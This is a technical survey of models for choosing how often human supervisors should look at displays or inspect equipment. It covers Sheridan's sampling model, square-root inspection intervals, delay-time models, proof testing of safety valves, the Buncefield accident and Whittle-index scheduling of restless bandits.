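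An old reading can lose all its value even though it still helps the operator predict the temperature. Once the chance that the cold material is still cold falls below a third, the low setting is better whatever she saw, so the reading no longer affects what she does.

### The best interval

Let x₀ be the last reading and t the time since she took it. The expected payoff at that moment is

U(t) = Σ p(x₀) × max_y Σ p(x | x₀, t) × V(x, y),

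where p(x | x₀, t) is the probability of x given the old reading. The inner sum is the payoff she expects from a setting after one particular reading, and the outer sum averages over all the readings she might have had. If each look costs c and she looks every T minutes, her average net payoff is

N(T) = (1/T) × [∫₀ᵀ U(t) dt − c].

The optimal interval, T*, maximizes N(T). If the interval is very short, the cost of looking, c/T, outweighs everything else, and if it is very long, the operator earns little more than if she never looked.

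The operator should look again at the best interval, T*, when her expected payoff at that moment, U(T*), has fallen to the average net payoff of the whole cycle, N(T*). While her expected payoff is above the average, waiting raises the average, and once it is below, she has waited too long. This threshold serves the same purpose as Elkind's q, but it follows from the payoffs and the cost of a look.

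### Uncertainty that keeps growing

If a mismatch between heater and material loses the plant C(x − y)² per minute, doubling the error quadruples the loss. C converts squared degrees into money or some other unit. The expected squared error is the variance of the forecast plus the square of the gap between the forecast and the setting. The operator can remove the gap by setting the heater to the forecast, which leaves only the variance.

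Suppose first that the temperature drifts like a random walk, with no tendency to return to an average. Her best forecast is always the last reading, and its variance grows as gt, where g is the growth per minute. The expected loss rises steadily from zero just after a look to CgT just before the next, so it averages CgT/2. Adding the cost of looking gives

average cost per minute = c/T + CgT/2.

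Setting the derivative, −c/T² + Cg/2, to zero gives

T* = √(2c/(Cg)).

With C at 0.5, g at 0.4 and c at 1, the best interval is √10, or about 3.2 minutes. At that interval, the operator loses 0.32 units a minute to looking and another 0.32 to errors. These two losses are always equal at the optimum for this kind of process.

Because the best interval grows with the square root of the cost of a look, quadrupling that cost only doubles the interval. An operator who looks twice or half as often as she should raises the total cost only 25 percent above the minimum.

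The square root also distinguishes this model from Senders' rule, in which the rate of looking is proportional to bandwidth. If the variance of one source grows eight times as fast as that of another, and the costs are the same for both, the operator should look at it only 2.8 times as often. A look costs the same however fast the process changes, so the operator accepts a larger error on the faster source.

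Senders' results don't settle whether people look at dials in proportion to bandwidth or to its square root. On the six-dial panel, the fastest dial had 16 times the bandwidth of the slowest and got 3.7 times as many looks after correction, close to the 4 that a square root would give. On the four-dial panel, the fitted line gives a ratio of 6.4 for an eightfold difference in bandwidth, which is closer to the 8 that proportional sampling would give than to the 2.8 from a square root. The students were also detecting crossings, which is a different task from matching a setting to an input.

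### Uncertainty that levels off

Most temperatures do not drift without limit. Suppose the material returns towards an average, so that the variance of the forecast grows as A(1 − e^(−bt)). It starts at zero and approaches A, the variance of the temperature over the long run, at a speed set by b. The average cost becomes

c/T + CA − CA(1 − e^(−bT))/(bT).

Differentiating and collecting terms gives the condition

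e^(−bT)(1 + bT) = 1 − bc/(CA).

The left side falls from 1 towards 0 as T increases, so the equation has a solution only if c is less than CA/b, the most that a single look can save. Just after a look, the operator avoids the full loss of CA per minute. This saving then fades as e^(−bt), so its total over all later time is CA/b. If a look costs that much or more, she should never look.

If A = 4, b = 0.1 per minute and C = 0.5, an operator who never looks loses 2 units a minute, and a look can save at most 20 units. The variance at first grows by bA = 0.4 per minute, the same rate as in the random walk above.

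| Cost of a look, c | T* for the random walk (minutes) | T* when uncertainty levels off (minutes) | Average cost per minute when it levels off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 6.3 | 8.2 | 1.12 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 16.8 | 1.63 |
| 19 | 13.8 | 47.4 | 1.98 |
| 20 or more | 14.1 or more | never look | 2.00 |

When each look has a low cost, the best interval between looks is similar for the two processes, because the operator looks again before the levelling off has had much effect. If a look costs 1 unit, looking every 3.6 minutes reduces the average cost to 0.60 units a minute, from 2 units a minute for never looking. If each look takes 15 seconds, watching continuously would cost 4 units a minute.

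When each look has a high cost, the long-run average is almost as good a guide as an old reading. If each look costs 19 units, the best interval is 47 minutes, but this lowers the total cost by only about 1 percent compared with never looking. Looking every ten minutes would bring the total to 2.64 units a minute, a third more than the minimum and well above the cost of never looking.

These figures assume that the heater setting follows the forecast back towards the average between looks. But Sheridan's supervisor resets the controls only when she looks, so each setting must last the whole interval. This makes no difference for the random walk, since the forecast stays at the last reading. For the temperature that returns to its average, a fixed setting shortens the best interval only slightly when a look costs 1, to 3.5 minutes, but looking stops being worthwhile at a cost of about 16 instead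 of 20.

### What the supervisor has to know

To use the model, the supervisor needs a payoff for every combination of input and setting. Squared error is convenient because it makes the best setting equal to the forecast, but in a real reactor, ten degrees too much heat may do far more damage than ten too little. She would then set the heater below the forecast, and by a larger margin if her last reading was older. The general formula for U(t) covers this case, but it no longer gives a simple expression for T*.

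She must also know how fast her uncertainty grows after a look, which requires g for the random walk and both A and b for the temperature that levels off. She can estimate these from past readings if the process is stationary. But an operator who decides that looking is not worthwhile will get no more readings, so she will not find out if the material becomes more variable and looking becomes worthwhile again.

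The third requirement is a value for c, the loss from each look, in the same units as the payoff. Sheridan's procedure takes c as given, and it is hard to quantify the attention that a look takes from other work. For the random walk, though, even a fourfold error in c raises the average total loss by only 25 percent.

The model also assumes that each look reveals the current value of x and that x keeps varying, so checks for hidden failures need a different calculation.

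### People who would not wait

Sheridan and Rouse (1972), in *Supervisory sampling and control*, tested how people handle this choice. They passed white noise, a signal whose successive values are unrelated, through a second-order filter. The output of such a filter usually moves smoothly and keeps going in the same direction for a while, so people can predict it only a short time ahead. Participants had to predict this output at their own pace, deciding when to take a sample and what value to give the control variable until the next one.

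Each participant's score combined the two costs in Sheridan's model: the cost of samples averaged over time, and the mean squared difference between the signal and the participant's setting. A longer interval between samples reduced the first cost and increased the second. Since the experimenters had chosen the signal and the costs, they could calculate the optimal strategy and compare it with what each participant did.

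Sheridan and Rouse found that people consistently departed from the optimum in several ways. For example, they tended not to choose a long prediction interval even when the optimal strategy required it. Senders' students had similarly returned early to slow dials, but forgetting could explain that, and they faced no explicit penalty for looking. In the prediction task, each early sample directly worsened the score.

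To measure the departures, Sheridan and Rouse worked out what signal would have made each person's behaviour most nearly optimal and compared its parameters with the real ones. Under the random-walk formula, for example, someone who looks every two minutes when the best interval is four is behaving as if g were four times its true value. She may believe that the signal is less predictable than it is.

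The same interval would also be optimal for someone who knew g perfectly but treated a sample as having a quarter of its stated cost, or an error as four times as bad. T* depends only on the ratio c/(Cg), so a researcher cannot use the intervals alone to tell these explanations apart. The control settings people choose provide some further evidence. A person who expects the signal to return quickly to its average will set the control near that average, while someone who just dislikes large errors will have no reason to. If halving the interval raises the total cost by only 25 percent, as in the random walk, people may also fail to notice from their scores that they are looking too often.

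### Letting the control task set the interval

Two years before Sheridan's paper, Baron and Kleinman (1968), in *The Human as an Optimal Controller and Information Processor*, derived looking intervals for a pilot who controls what he watches. They objected that most earlier models treated the operator only as a monitor, so the demands of control had little or no part in deciding where to look. Carbonell's queueing model included the pilot's corrections, but they considered its treatment of them rudimentary.

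Baron and Kleinman assumed that a well-trained, well-motivated pilot acts almost optimally within his physical limits, which they represented as a time delay and random noise in everything he sees. In their model, the pilot sees all the displays all the time, but with less noise on the one he looks at directly, so looking at a display improves a reading he already has from peripheral vision. They based this on experiments by Levison and Elkind, in which pilots under some conditions could control a second axis (such as roll, in addition to pitch) that they saw only in the corner of the eye.

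The model has three linked parts:

- A Kalman filter, a procedure for tracking a changing quantity through noisy readings, estimates the state of the aircraft. It combines readings with forecasts as in Smallwood's appendix.
- A controller makes corrections in proportion to the estimated deviations. The proportion, called the gain, L, depends on how the aircraft responds and on the penalties for deviations and for control effort.
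- A sampler chooses where to look so as to keep the total cost as low as possible.

For a single quantity, if the control effort has a weight of 1, imperfect knowledge adds

L² × (average variance of the estimation error)

to the cost. An error in the estimate matters only through the wrong correction it causes, so it matters more when the gain is high. Someone who only monitors might treat errors on all the displays as equally important. For a pilot who also controls, the gains supply the weights, and a change in the control task changes where he should look.

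If the pilot's control directly sets the speed at which a deviation grows or shrinks, and the penalty on the squared deviation is 10, the optimal gain is √10 and the weight on the estimation error is 10. If the deviation also tends to grow by itself, at a rate equal to its own size each second, the gain rises to 1 + √11, or about 4.3, and the weight to 18.6. An estimation error on this unstable axis therefore counts nearly twice as much, even though the penalty on the deviation hasn't changed. The pilot also has a second reason to watch the axis, because his uncertainty about it grows faster between looks.

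This could explain why Major Fisher, in the simulator, watched the localizer and glide path so closely although their needles barely moved. In Baron and Kleinman's model, the pilot knows what he did with the controls but not how gusts have moved the aircraft, so his corrections don't reduce the uncertainty that builds up between looks. If Fisher kept the needles still because he cared more about small deviations, his gains would have been higher and he should have looked more often.

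To find the best pattern of looks, Baron and Kleinman assumed that it repeats with some period T. Without this assumption, the problem has no unique answer, because changing a few looks does not change an average over unlimited time. Within one period, the pilot may look at a display several times at uneven intervals. The analyst finds the best pattern for each T and then chooses the T with the lowest cost.

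In one example, a pilot looked at each of two displays once per period. Each eye movement took 0.1 seconds, during which the pilot saw both displays only peripherally. Shorter periods waste more time on eye movements, but longer ones leave each display out of direct view for longer. The model does not need a separate penalty for each look, though the analyst can add one. For two identical axes, the best period was about 1.1 seconds, which leaves about 0.45 seconds for each display. When one axis was less stable than the other, the pilot had to look at its display for longer. If the difference was large enough, the best strategy was to look at that display all the time and follow the other in peripheral vision.

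Baron and Kleinman had no data from an equivalent task to compare with the 1.1 seconds. Levison and Elkind's pilots had tracked two similar axes and divided their time about equally between them, as the model predicts, but their average periods were 2.5 to 3 seconds. The signals in that experiment varied more slowly, so Baron and Kleinman thought they could not reasonably compare the periods. The model also requires values for the noise in direct and peripheral vision, which they chose arbitrarily for the example and expected to be hard to measure.

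## Inspection intervals for hidden failures

Sheridan's supervisor usually learns something when she checks the temperature, because it has changed since her last check. Her checks of the coolant pump, which fails once in 1,000 hours on average, can give the same result for months. The pump's motor may keep humming after a failure, so she can detect it only by walking to the pump and opening a test tap. Engineers call this a hidden failure. The textbook chapter *Inspection Policies* gives the examples of standby generators and stored missiles, which can be broken for a long time before anyone needs them.

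### The basic interval

An operator who checks every T hours, at a cost of c per check, spends c/T an hour on checking. A failure is about equally likely at any moment between two checks, so on average it stays hidden for T/2 hours. If each hidden hour costs k, the average failure costs kT/2. With λ failures an hour,

average cost per hour = c/T + λkT/2.

This is Sheridan's cost for the random walk with λk in place of Cg, so the best interval is

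T* = √(2c/(λk)).

For the pump, λ is 0.001. If a check costs 1 unit and a hidden failure costs 20 units an hour, T* is √(2/0.02), or 10 hours. A failure then stays hidden for 5 hours on average and costs 100 units. This averages 0.1 units an hour over the 1,000 hours between failures, the same as the operator spends on checks.

The formula is an approximation for rare failures. The exact interval, which minimises the expected cost up to the discovery of a failure, satisfies

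e^(λT) − 1 − λT = λc/k.

The exact interval for the pump is 9.98 hours. Even if a check cost 1,000 units, the exact interval would be 300 hours and the approximate one 316.

### The square-root law

Suppose the plant buys a better pump, which fails a hundred times less often, once in 100,000 hours. Because λ is under a square root, the operator should check this pump only ten times less often, every 100 hours. A failure then stays hidden for 50 hours on average, ten times longer than before.

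The total cost falls from 0.2 units an hour to 0.02. It would be 0.101 if she kept checking every 10 hours, nearly all of it from the checks. Stretching the interval a hundredfold to 1,000 hours would give the same total, but nearly all of it would come from hidden failures.

At the best interval, about one check in a hundred finds the old pump broken, and one in a thousand finds the new pump broken. The operator of a very reliable machine should therefore expect almost all her checks to find no failure.

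The 50-hour delay is acceptable only because the loss grows steadily with time. If a failed pump ruined the reactor within an hour, the operator would almost always find the failure too late, and a model of failures with deadlines would fit this case better.

### Machines that wear out

If a pump's failure rate is constant, a pump that is working when checked is as good as new, so the best schedule spaces the checks equally. In 1963 Barlow, Hunter and Proschan worked out the best schedule for machines that age, and Barlow and Proschan included it in their 1965 book on reliability.

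Let F(t) be the chance that the machine has failed by age t, and f(t) its density, so that f(t) × dt is the chance of a failure in the short time dt at age t. The checks come at ages t₁, t₂ and so on. Now imagine moving check n later by dt. Any failure since the previous check stays hidden for dt longer, which adds an expected cost of

k × [F(tₙ) − F(tₙ₋₁)] × dt.

But a failure during dt itself now comes to light at check n instead of check n + 1. That saves the delay until the next check and the cost of making it:

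f(tₙ) × dt × [k(tₙ₊₁ − tₙ) + c].

On the best schedule the added cost equals the saving, so

tₙ₊₁ − tₙ = [F(tₙ) − F(tₙ₋₁)] / f(tₙ) − c/k.

Each interval determines the next, so the only choice is when to make the first check. Kaio and Osaki (1988), in *Inspection policies*, describe the method as trial and error. The first check was too late if a later gap comes out longer than the one before it, and too early if a gap comes out negative. The method requires a condition on f which implies that the failure rate never falls with age.

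*Inspection Policies* gives the example of a machine whose probability of failing within t hours is F(t) = 1 − e^(−(t/500)²). Its average life is 443 hours, and its failure rate, t/125,000 per hour, rises in proportion to its age. A check costs as much as 10 hours of hidden failure. The last column of the table uses the square-root formula with the failure rate at the previous check.

| Check | Age of machine (hours) | Hours since previous check | Square-root formula (hours) |
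|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 205.6 | 205.6 | – |
| 2 | 307.6 | 102.0 | 110 |
| 3 | 392.3 | 84.7 | 90 |
| 4 | 467.5 | 75.2 | 80 |
| 5 | 536.5 | 69.0 | 73 |
| 10 | 828.2 | 53.4 | 57 |

The checks move closer together because an old machine is more likely to fail in the next hour than a young one. The square-root formula gives slightly longer gaps because the failure rate keeps rising after the check. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* (Keller, 1974) avoids trial and error by treating the checks as a continuous density, which rises with the square root of the failure rate. Keller's method puts the first check rather early, at 178 hours, but the tenth at 825.5 hours.

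Such differences hardly affect the cost. When Kaio and Osaki compared three simpler schedules with the best one for another ageing machine, each cost less than half a percent more. But for the machine in the table, the best fixed interval, 94 hours, costs about 11 percent more than the shrinking schedule, mainly because it wastes checks while the machine is new and unlikely to fail.

### Checks that miss the failure

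Suppose a check detects a failed machine only with probability p, and that each check is an independent try. The first check comes T/2 hours after the failure on average, and each miss adds another T. The average number of misses is (1 − p)/p, so the average delay is

T/2 + T(1 − p)/p = T(2 − p)/(2p).

Putting this delay into the cost gives

T* = √(2c/(λk)) × √(p/(2 − p)).

If the test tap reveals a failed coolant pump only half the time, the best interval drops from 10 hours to 5.8. The average delay in detecting a failure still rises from 5 hours to 8.7, and the total cost rises from 0.20 to 0.35 units an hour. Keeping the old interval would cost 0.40, so checking more often removes only about a quarter of the added cost.

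A fallible check also leaves some doubt when it finds nothing. Suppose the chance that the pump has failed has reached 1 percent, and the operator makes a check that detects four failures in five. If she finds nothing wrong, the chance drops to 0.2 percent. If it then rises by 0.1 percentage points an hour, it returns to 1 percent after eight hours, compared with ten hours for a pump known to be working.

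When checks can miss a failure, the first interval should be longer than the others. In one of Kaio and Osaki's examples, with a constant failure rate and a 90 percent chance of detection, the first check comes after 15.1 units of time and the rest follow every 13.4. *A quickest detection problem with false negatives* (2022) also allows for missed failures, and derives exact inspection times using a probability of failure that changes abruptly at each negative result.

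False alarms raise the cost of a check. If 2 percent of checks on a working pump lead to a needless repair costing 50 units, the average check costs 1 unit more. This doubles c and lengthens the best interval for an otherwise perfect check from 10 hours to 14.

### Defects that appear before the failure

Many machines vibrate, overheat or leak before they fail, so an inspector can sometimes prevent a failure instead of finding it late. Wang's *Delay Time Modelling* describes a family of models that Christer first proposed in 1976 for building maintenance. The delay time is the time between when an inspection could first have revealed a defect and when the machine fails. In these models, everyone notices the failure immediately, and only the defect is hidden.

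The delay time depends on who is looking. In Wang's example, a rusty bracket gives way and a car's exhaust collapses. The driver, who doesn't normally look under the car, gets almost no warning, while a mechanic could have seen the rust weeks or months earlier.

A defect that appears u hours after a check causes a failure if its delay time is shorter than T − u, the time left until the next check. Suppose delay times follow an exponential distribution with an average of H. Averaged over all values of u, the share of defects that turn into failures is

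1 − (H/T) × (1 − e^(−T/H)),

which is about T/(2H) when T is much shorter than H. If H is 100 hours, checks every 10 hours let 5 percent of defects turn into failures, and checks every 100 hours let through 37 percent. But if every defect gave exactly 100 hours of warning, checks every 100 hours would catch them all. The modeller therefore needs to know how much the delay times vary as well as their average.

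When T is short, the model reduces to the basic one. If a failure costs B more than repairing the defect in time, k is B/H and

T* = √(2cH/(λB)).

A warning period four times as long allows an interval twice as long.

Wang describes an English teaching hospital that checked its infusion pumps every six months. For 105 volumetric pumps, the average delay time estimated from repair records was about 57 days. If defects appear evenly over time, about 70 percent of them would become failures between six-monthly checks. Staff estimated that a check cost £15 and a failure £2,000. With those costs, the best interval was about 30 days, at which about 22 percent of defects would become failures. For 35 peristaltic pumps, which had a longer delay time and a failure cost of £1,000, the best interval was about 70 days.

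The hospital had no cost records, and its staff found it extremely difficult to estimate the cost of a failure. Wang warned that a different estimate would have changed the recommendation. By the square-root law, a failure cost a quarter as large would at least double the interval. The case for checking more often than every six months is much stronger than the case for checking exactly every 30 days.

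Wang also reports that almost none of the delay-time case studies supported the assumption of perfect inspection. When records are poor, analysts ask technicians how long ago someone could have noticed a defect and how much longer the machine would have lasted. Technicians find these questions hard because usually nobody sees a defect begin.

Some failures produce symptoms only after a delay. A failed coolant pump, for example, eventually raises the reactor temperature, even if nobody tests the pump. *Inspection Procedures when Failure Symptoms Are Delayed* covers this case, in which the operator discovers the failure through a check or through its symptoms, whichever comes first. A check is worth less here than for a failure that never shows symptoms, because it saves only the time until the symptoms would have appeared.

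### Devices that act only on demand

An emergency shutdown valve may stand open for years. If it fails, nothing happens until the plant needs it, so engineers calculate its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it won't work when called on. Just after a successful test this is zero, and just before the next test it is about λT, so the average is

λT/2.

*Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, uses a valve with 0.016 dangerous failures a year. If the plant can test the valve only during a shutdown every four years, the average probability that it fails on demand is 0.016 × 4/2 = 0.032, or about one failure in 31 demands.

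Engineers often set a target for the average probability of failure on demand and calculate the test interval from it. *Proof Testing* (Green, 2016) describes the industry standard, which has four safety integrity levels. Level 1 allows an average probability between 0.01 and 0.1, and each higher level is ten times stricter. The limits apply to the sensor, logic and valve together, but to get the valve alone below 0.01, the plant would have to test it at least every 1.25 years.

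If the operator sets a target probability of failure on demand, the interval is twice that probability divided by the failure rate λ, with no square root. A valve 100 times more reliable therefore needs 100 times fewer tests. Under the cost rule it needs only ten times fewer, so its probability of failure on demand also falls. For a standby generator, *Inspection Policies* considers both minimizing expected cost and finding the longest interval that keeps the chance of failure in a power outage below a bound.

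In the cost rule for the valve, k is the rate of demands multiplied by the cost of an accident. If there is one demand every ten years, an accident costs a million units and a test costs a thousand, k is 100,000 a year and the best interval is 1.1 years. HSE also advises keeping the demand rate times the interval well below 1, so that a test usually reveals the failure before an emergency occurs. With tests every four years, that product would be 0.4.

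The plant in HSE's example can also move the valve part of the way every three months without shutting down. This partial test detects failures that occur at a rate of 0.009 a year but misses the others, which occur at 0.007. The average probability becomes

0.009 × 0.25/2 + 0.007 × 4/2 = 0.015.

Testing every hour would not bring it below 0.014. The earlier formula for imperfect checks would have given 0.005, because it assumes that misses are random and the next check may find what the last one missed. A partial test misses the same kinds of failure every time, and only a different test will find them. Some parts cannot be fully tested. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* gives the example of powder canisters for suppressing explosions, which a test would destroy.

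A test can also disable the device. The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, an official British report, explains how a petrol tank at the Buncefield depot overflowed in December 2005. The vapour exploded and injured more than 40 people. An independent switch should have stopped the filling, but its check lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position. The maintenance contractor thought the padlock was only meant to prevent tampering and never fitted it, so the periodic tests left the switch effectively inoperable, and more frequent tests of this kind would not have helped.

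### Inspectors and operators

The same tank had a gauge that staff could read in the control room. At 3:05 in the morning it stuck, and the level on the screen stopped rising while petrol kept flowing in. The gauge's alarms depended on the same reading, so they stayed silent. The tank began to overflow at 5:37, which gave the staff two and a half hours to notice, but the supervisors relied on the alarms instead of following the level themselves. Comparing two readings taken some minutes apart would probably have revealed the fault, since the level in a filling tank has to rise, whereas a single reading would have looked plausible.

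Someone monitoring automation faces the same trade-off between checks and delay as an inspector, and the same square-root rule applies. But an inspector has a written schedule and time set aside to follow it, and someone can revise the schedule from the records. A guideline from SINTEF, a Norwegian research organisation, includes procedures for recalculating failure rates and test intervals while an installation is running. Operators usually choose when to check while doing other work, often without a record of past checks from which to estimate λ. They may also have several machines due for a check at once.

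Operators' intervals are therefore irregular, which makes the average delay longer. A failure is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one, so if the gaps have an average of T and a standard deviation of s, the average delay is

(T/2) × (1 + s²/T²).

An operator who checks the coolant pump exactly every ten hours finds a failure after 5 hours on average. If her intervals still average ten hours but have a standard deviation of five, the average delay rises to 6.25 hours. If she checks at completely random moments, still every ten hours on average, the delay is 10 hours and the total cost is 0.3 units an hour, compared with 0.2 for evenly spaced checks. Shortening her average interval to 7.1 hours would reduce the cost of random checking only to 0.28.

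A timer would make the intervals more regular. At Buncefield, staff used alarm clocks to time the filling of tanks because the gauge kept sticking, according to an analysis by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The formula also assumes that long gaps between checks are no more likely when the machine is under strain. In a control room, operators may have the least time to check the equipment when it is under the most load.

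## Restless bandits: one observer and many machines

An operator who has twenty pumps and time for two checks an hour can't use the single-machine formula to decide which pump to check next. Mathematicians study such choices as bandit problems, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. In these problems, a gambler faces several slot machines, can play only one at a time and wants to win as much as possible in the long run.

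In the classic version, a slot machine does not change while the gambler plays another. Gittins and Jones found a simple solution for this case, described in *Markovian restless bandits and index policies* (Niño-Mora, 2023). The gambler calculates one number, called an index, for each machine from that machine alone. Always playing the machine with the highest index is optimal if later winnings count for a little less than earlier ones.

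Pumps can fail while the operator is busy elsewhere. In 1988 the mathematician Peter Whittle dropped the assumption that unplayed machines do not change, and called the new problem restless. One of his examples was an aircraft tracking enemy submarines, which keep moving when unobserved.

In a restless bandit model of the plant, each machine is an "arm", and the operator plays an arm by checking the machine. She can check only a few machines at a time. An arm's state is the probability she assigns to the machine having failed. For a machine that fails rarely, at a rate of λ per hour, this probability is about λt at t hours after the last check. She repairs any failed machine she finds, so a check resets the probability to zero.

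A computer could in principle find the best schedule by examining every combination of states. But if each of the twenty pumps can have gone between 1 and 100 hours without a check, there are 10⁴⁰ combinations.

### The price of a check

Whittle made the problem manageable by limiting the operator to M checks per step on average rather than at every step, so she could make five checks in one hour and none in the next. This has the same effect as imposing a fixed penalty for each check, set so that she makes M checks on average. She can then decide about each machine as if it were the only one. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (2024) explains that this constant penalty replaces an opportunity cost that varies with the state of all the other machines.

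The Whittle index of a machine is the penalty per check at which checking it now and waiting are equally good. A machine with a high index is worth checking even when the penalty is large. The actual limit is M checks at a time, so the operator checks the M machines with the highest indices.

For rare failures, the index follows from the single-machine cost of c/t + kλt/2 an hour. As in Sheridan's model, checking and waiting are equally good when the operator's expected loss at that moment, kλt, has risen to this average:

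kλt = c/t + kλt/2.

Solving for c gives the index:

kλt²/2.

This is the formula for the best single-machine interval, solved for the price of a check instead of the time between checks. The exact index, without the assumption that λt is small, is (k/λ) × [1 − (1 + λt)e^(−λt)]. As t grows, the index levels off at k/λ, because a repaired machine runs for an average of 1/λ hours before it fails again, so the average saving from a repair can't exceed k/λ.

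### Present risk and the index

Suppose the operator can check one of two machines:

| Machine | kλ | Hours since last check | Present risk, kλt | Index, kλt²/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 8 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| B | 0.05 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

An operator who ranked machines by present risk, much as Carbonell's pilot ranks instruments, would check machine B, but machine A has the higher index.

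This is because a check lowers a machine's risk by its present amount for every hour until the operator would have checked it anyway. B's risk grows quickly, so she will have to return to it soon whatever she does now. Checking B saves 0.20 units an hour for a short time, while checking A saves 0.16 units an hour for longer.

The index also equals the loss that one extra check prevents. An operator who checks a machine r times an hour leaves t = 1/r hours between checks and loses kλ/(2r) an hour to hidden failures. Differentiating this loss with respect to r shows that an additional check prevents a loss of about kλ/(2r²), or kλt²/2. If she has been checking A every eight hours and B every four, moving one check from B to A reduces the loss on A by about 0.64 units and increases the loss on B by about 0.40.

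The choice of rule can matter a great deal on a larger panel. Suppose the plant has ten machines with a kλ of 0.01 and ten with a kλ of 0.25, and the operator makes two checks an hour.

| Rule | Hours between checks, kλ = 0.01 | Hours between checks, kλ = 0.25 | Loss per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest index | 30 | 6 | 9 |
| Highest present risk | 130 | 5.2 | 13 |
| Each machine in turn | 10 | 10 | 13 |

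Ranking by present risk makes the frequency of checks proportional to kλ, so the operator leaves the safer machines unchecked for more than five days. She loses as much as if she had checked all the machines in turn. In general, with n machines and R evenly spaced checks an hour, both rules lose n × Σkλ/(2R). Ranking by the index makes the frequency proportional to the square root of kλ, and the loss is (Σ√(kλ))²/(2R).

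Under the index rule, each of the twenty machines has an index of 4.5 when its next check is due. This is the value of the operator's time, the part of c that comes from neglecting the other machines. Sheridan's model and the inspection formulas take c as an input, but here this part follows from the number of machines and the time available. A second operator would halve the loss and reduce this part of c to a quarter of its value.

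The two rankings agree when the machines are identical, because both put the machine that has gone unchecked longest first. Liu, Weber and Zhao proved in *Indexability and whittle index for restless bandit problems involving reset processes* that the index rule is optimal for identical arms that a check resets.

### When the index exists and when it is optimal

An arm has a Whittle index only if it is indexable, meaning that as the price of a check rises, the set of states in which it is best to wait never loses a member. The pump meets this condition. If it is not worth checking after eight hours at a price of 1, it is not worth checking then at a price of 2 either. Other arms can violate the condition, because one action now may make several later ones unnecessary. Raising the price of every action can then make the first one more attractive.

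Whittle knew of no simple test for indexability. *Conditions for indexability of restless bandits* (2020) gives two general conditions that guarantee it, together with an algorithm for computing the index. Where no formula is available, a computer can find the index by trial. *Age of Information Optimization for Status Updates* (2026) uses bisection. The algorithm starts with a range of prices, tests whether waiting is best at the middle one, discards half the range, and repeats.

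Even for indexable arms, choosing the highest index is usually not exactly optimal. Weber and Weiss (1990), in *On an index policy for restless bandits*, studied the limit in which the numbers of arms and simultaneous actions grow in a fixed ratio. In this limit, the best policy under the strict constraint achieves the same average reward per arm as the best policy under Whittle's relaxed constraint. The index policy also achieves this reward, but only if the population of arms settles into the same steady mix of states from any starting mix. Niño-Mora notes that this condition is typically hard to check, though Weber and Weiss proved it for arms with three states.

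The index policy can also fail badly. *Indexability is Not Enough for Whittle* (2022) constructs examples based on health workers who choose which patients to contact. All the arms are indexable, yet the best policy earns at least (1 − ε)/(1 − γ) times as much as the index policy, where γ is the weight of the next period's reward relative to this one's and ε is a parameter between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99 and ε at 0.1, this bound is 90, and it does not shrink as the number of patients grows. However, the examples were designed to make the index policy perform badly, and unlike the pumps after a check, the patients do not simply return to a fresh state after each contact.

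Finding the optimal policy is often impractical. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1994) proved in *The Complexity of Optimal Queueing Network Control* that the restless bandit problem is PSPACE-hard, even if every arm changes in a completely predictable way. This means it is at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows only as a power of the problem's size. No known method solves every case of it in a running time that also grows only as a power of the size. The proof covers restless bandits in general, so special cases such as the pumps may be easier.

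### Age of information

Communication engineers reached nearly the same index by studying a base station that collects readings from many wireless sensors, only one of which can transmit at a time. The age of information is the time since a sensor generated the latest reading the station has received. It rises by one at each time step and drops when a new reading arrives. For a pump, the age t is the time since the last check, and kλt is the penalty for a reading of that age.

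Tripathi and Modiano (2019), in *A Whittle Index Approach to Minimizing Functions of Age of Information*, let the cost per step, f(h), be any function that never falls with the age h. If every transmission succeeds, the index is

h × f(h + 1) − [f(1) + f(2) + … + f(h)].

With f(h) = kλh, this comes to kλh(h + 1)/2, which differs from kλt²/2 only because time moves in steps.

The formula also covers losses that do not grow steadily. Suppose a plant pays a fine of 1 for every hour in which its last reading of a tank is at least ten hours old. The index is zero until the reading is more than eight hours old, jumps to 9 at nine hours and stays there. The operator can ignore the tank for eight hours and should then try to check it before the fines begin.

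Tripathi and Modiano proved that the index policy is exactly optimal for two sources with reliable transmission, even if their cost functions differ. They also found that if the cost triples with each step of age, any policy that picks at random between two identical sources with fixed probabilities has an infinite average cost, while alternating between them keeps the cost finite.

In *On The Optimality of The Whittle's Index Policy*, Maatouk, Kriouile and colleagues (2020) proved that Whittle's index policy is optimal for networks with unreliable transmission in the limit of many users, under an assumption they verified only numerically. Kriouile, Assaad and Maatouk (2021) removed this assumption for specific network settings in *On the Global Optimality of Whittle's index policy*.

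Conditional sampling times the next look by what the last reading showed, which age does not capture. *Uncertainty-of-Information Scheduling* (2021) therefore calculates the index from the monitor's belief about each source. Meshram, Krishna and Kaza (2026), in *Whittle Index Policy for Three State Collapsing Bandits*, extended the belief approach to arms with three states, such as a machine that can be sound, worn or broken. The planner sees an arm's state only when she selects that arm. They found that, under certain conditions, the best policy is to act once the belief passes a threshold.

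### Microscopes, repairs and robots

The index policy's advantage over simpler rules varies between applications. *Restless Multi-Process Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications to Self-Driving Microscopies* (2025) applies it to a microscope that must choose which wells of living cells to image. Over 240 steps, the policy's regret (its total shortfall from a better-informed benchmark policy) was 93 percent lower than that of imaging the wells in turn. But a version that ignored future rewards did only slightly worse, so most of the gain came from tracking the cells' current state.

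Planning ahead mattered more in *A belief-state restless bandit model for treatment adherence* (2026), which simulates patients who may stop taking their medicine. The index policy earned 10 to 15 percent more on average than a myopic rule, which considers only the immediate reward. In the worst cases, the myopic rule earned about a third less than the index policy. The largest gains came from scenarios chosen to stress the myopic rule, so they probably overstate the usual benefit.

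In maintenance, repair crews are often the scarce resource. *A unifying computations of Whittle's Index for Markovian bandits* (2019) derives an index for machines that deteriorate step by step and share a smaller number of repairmen. Niño-Mora also describes a model by Gerum and colleagues for scheduling railway inspections and maintenance, which performed well in a test based on data.

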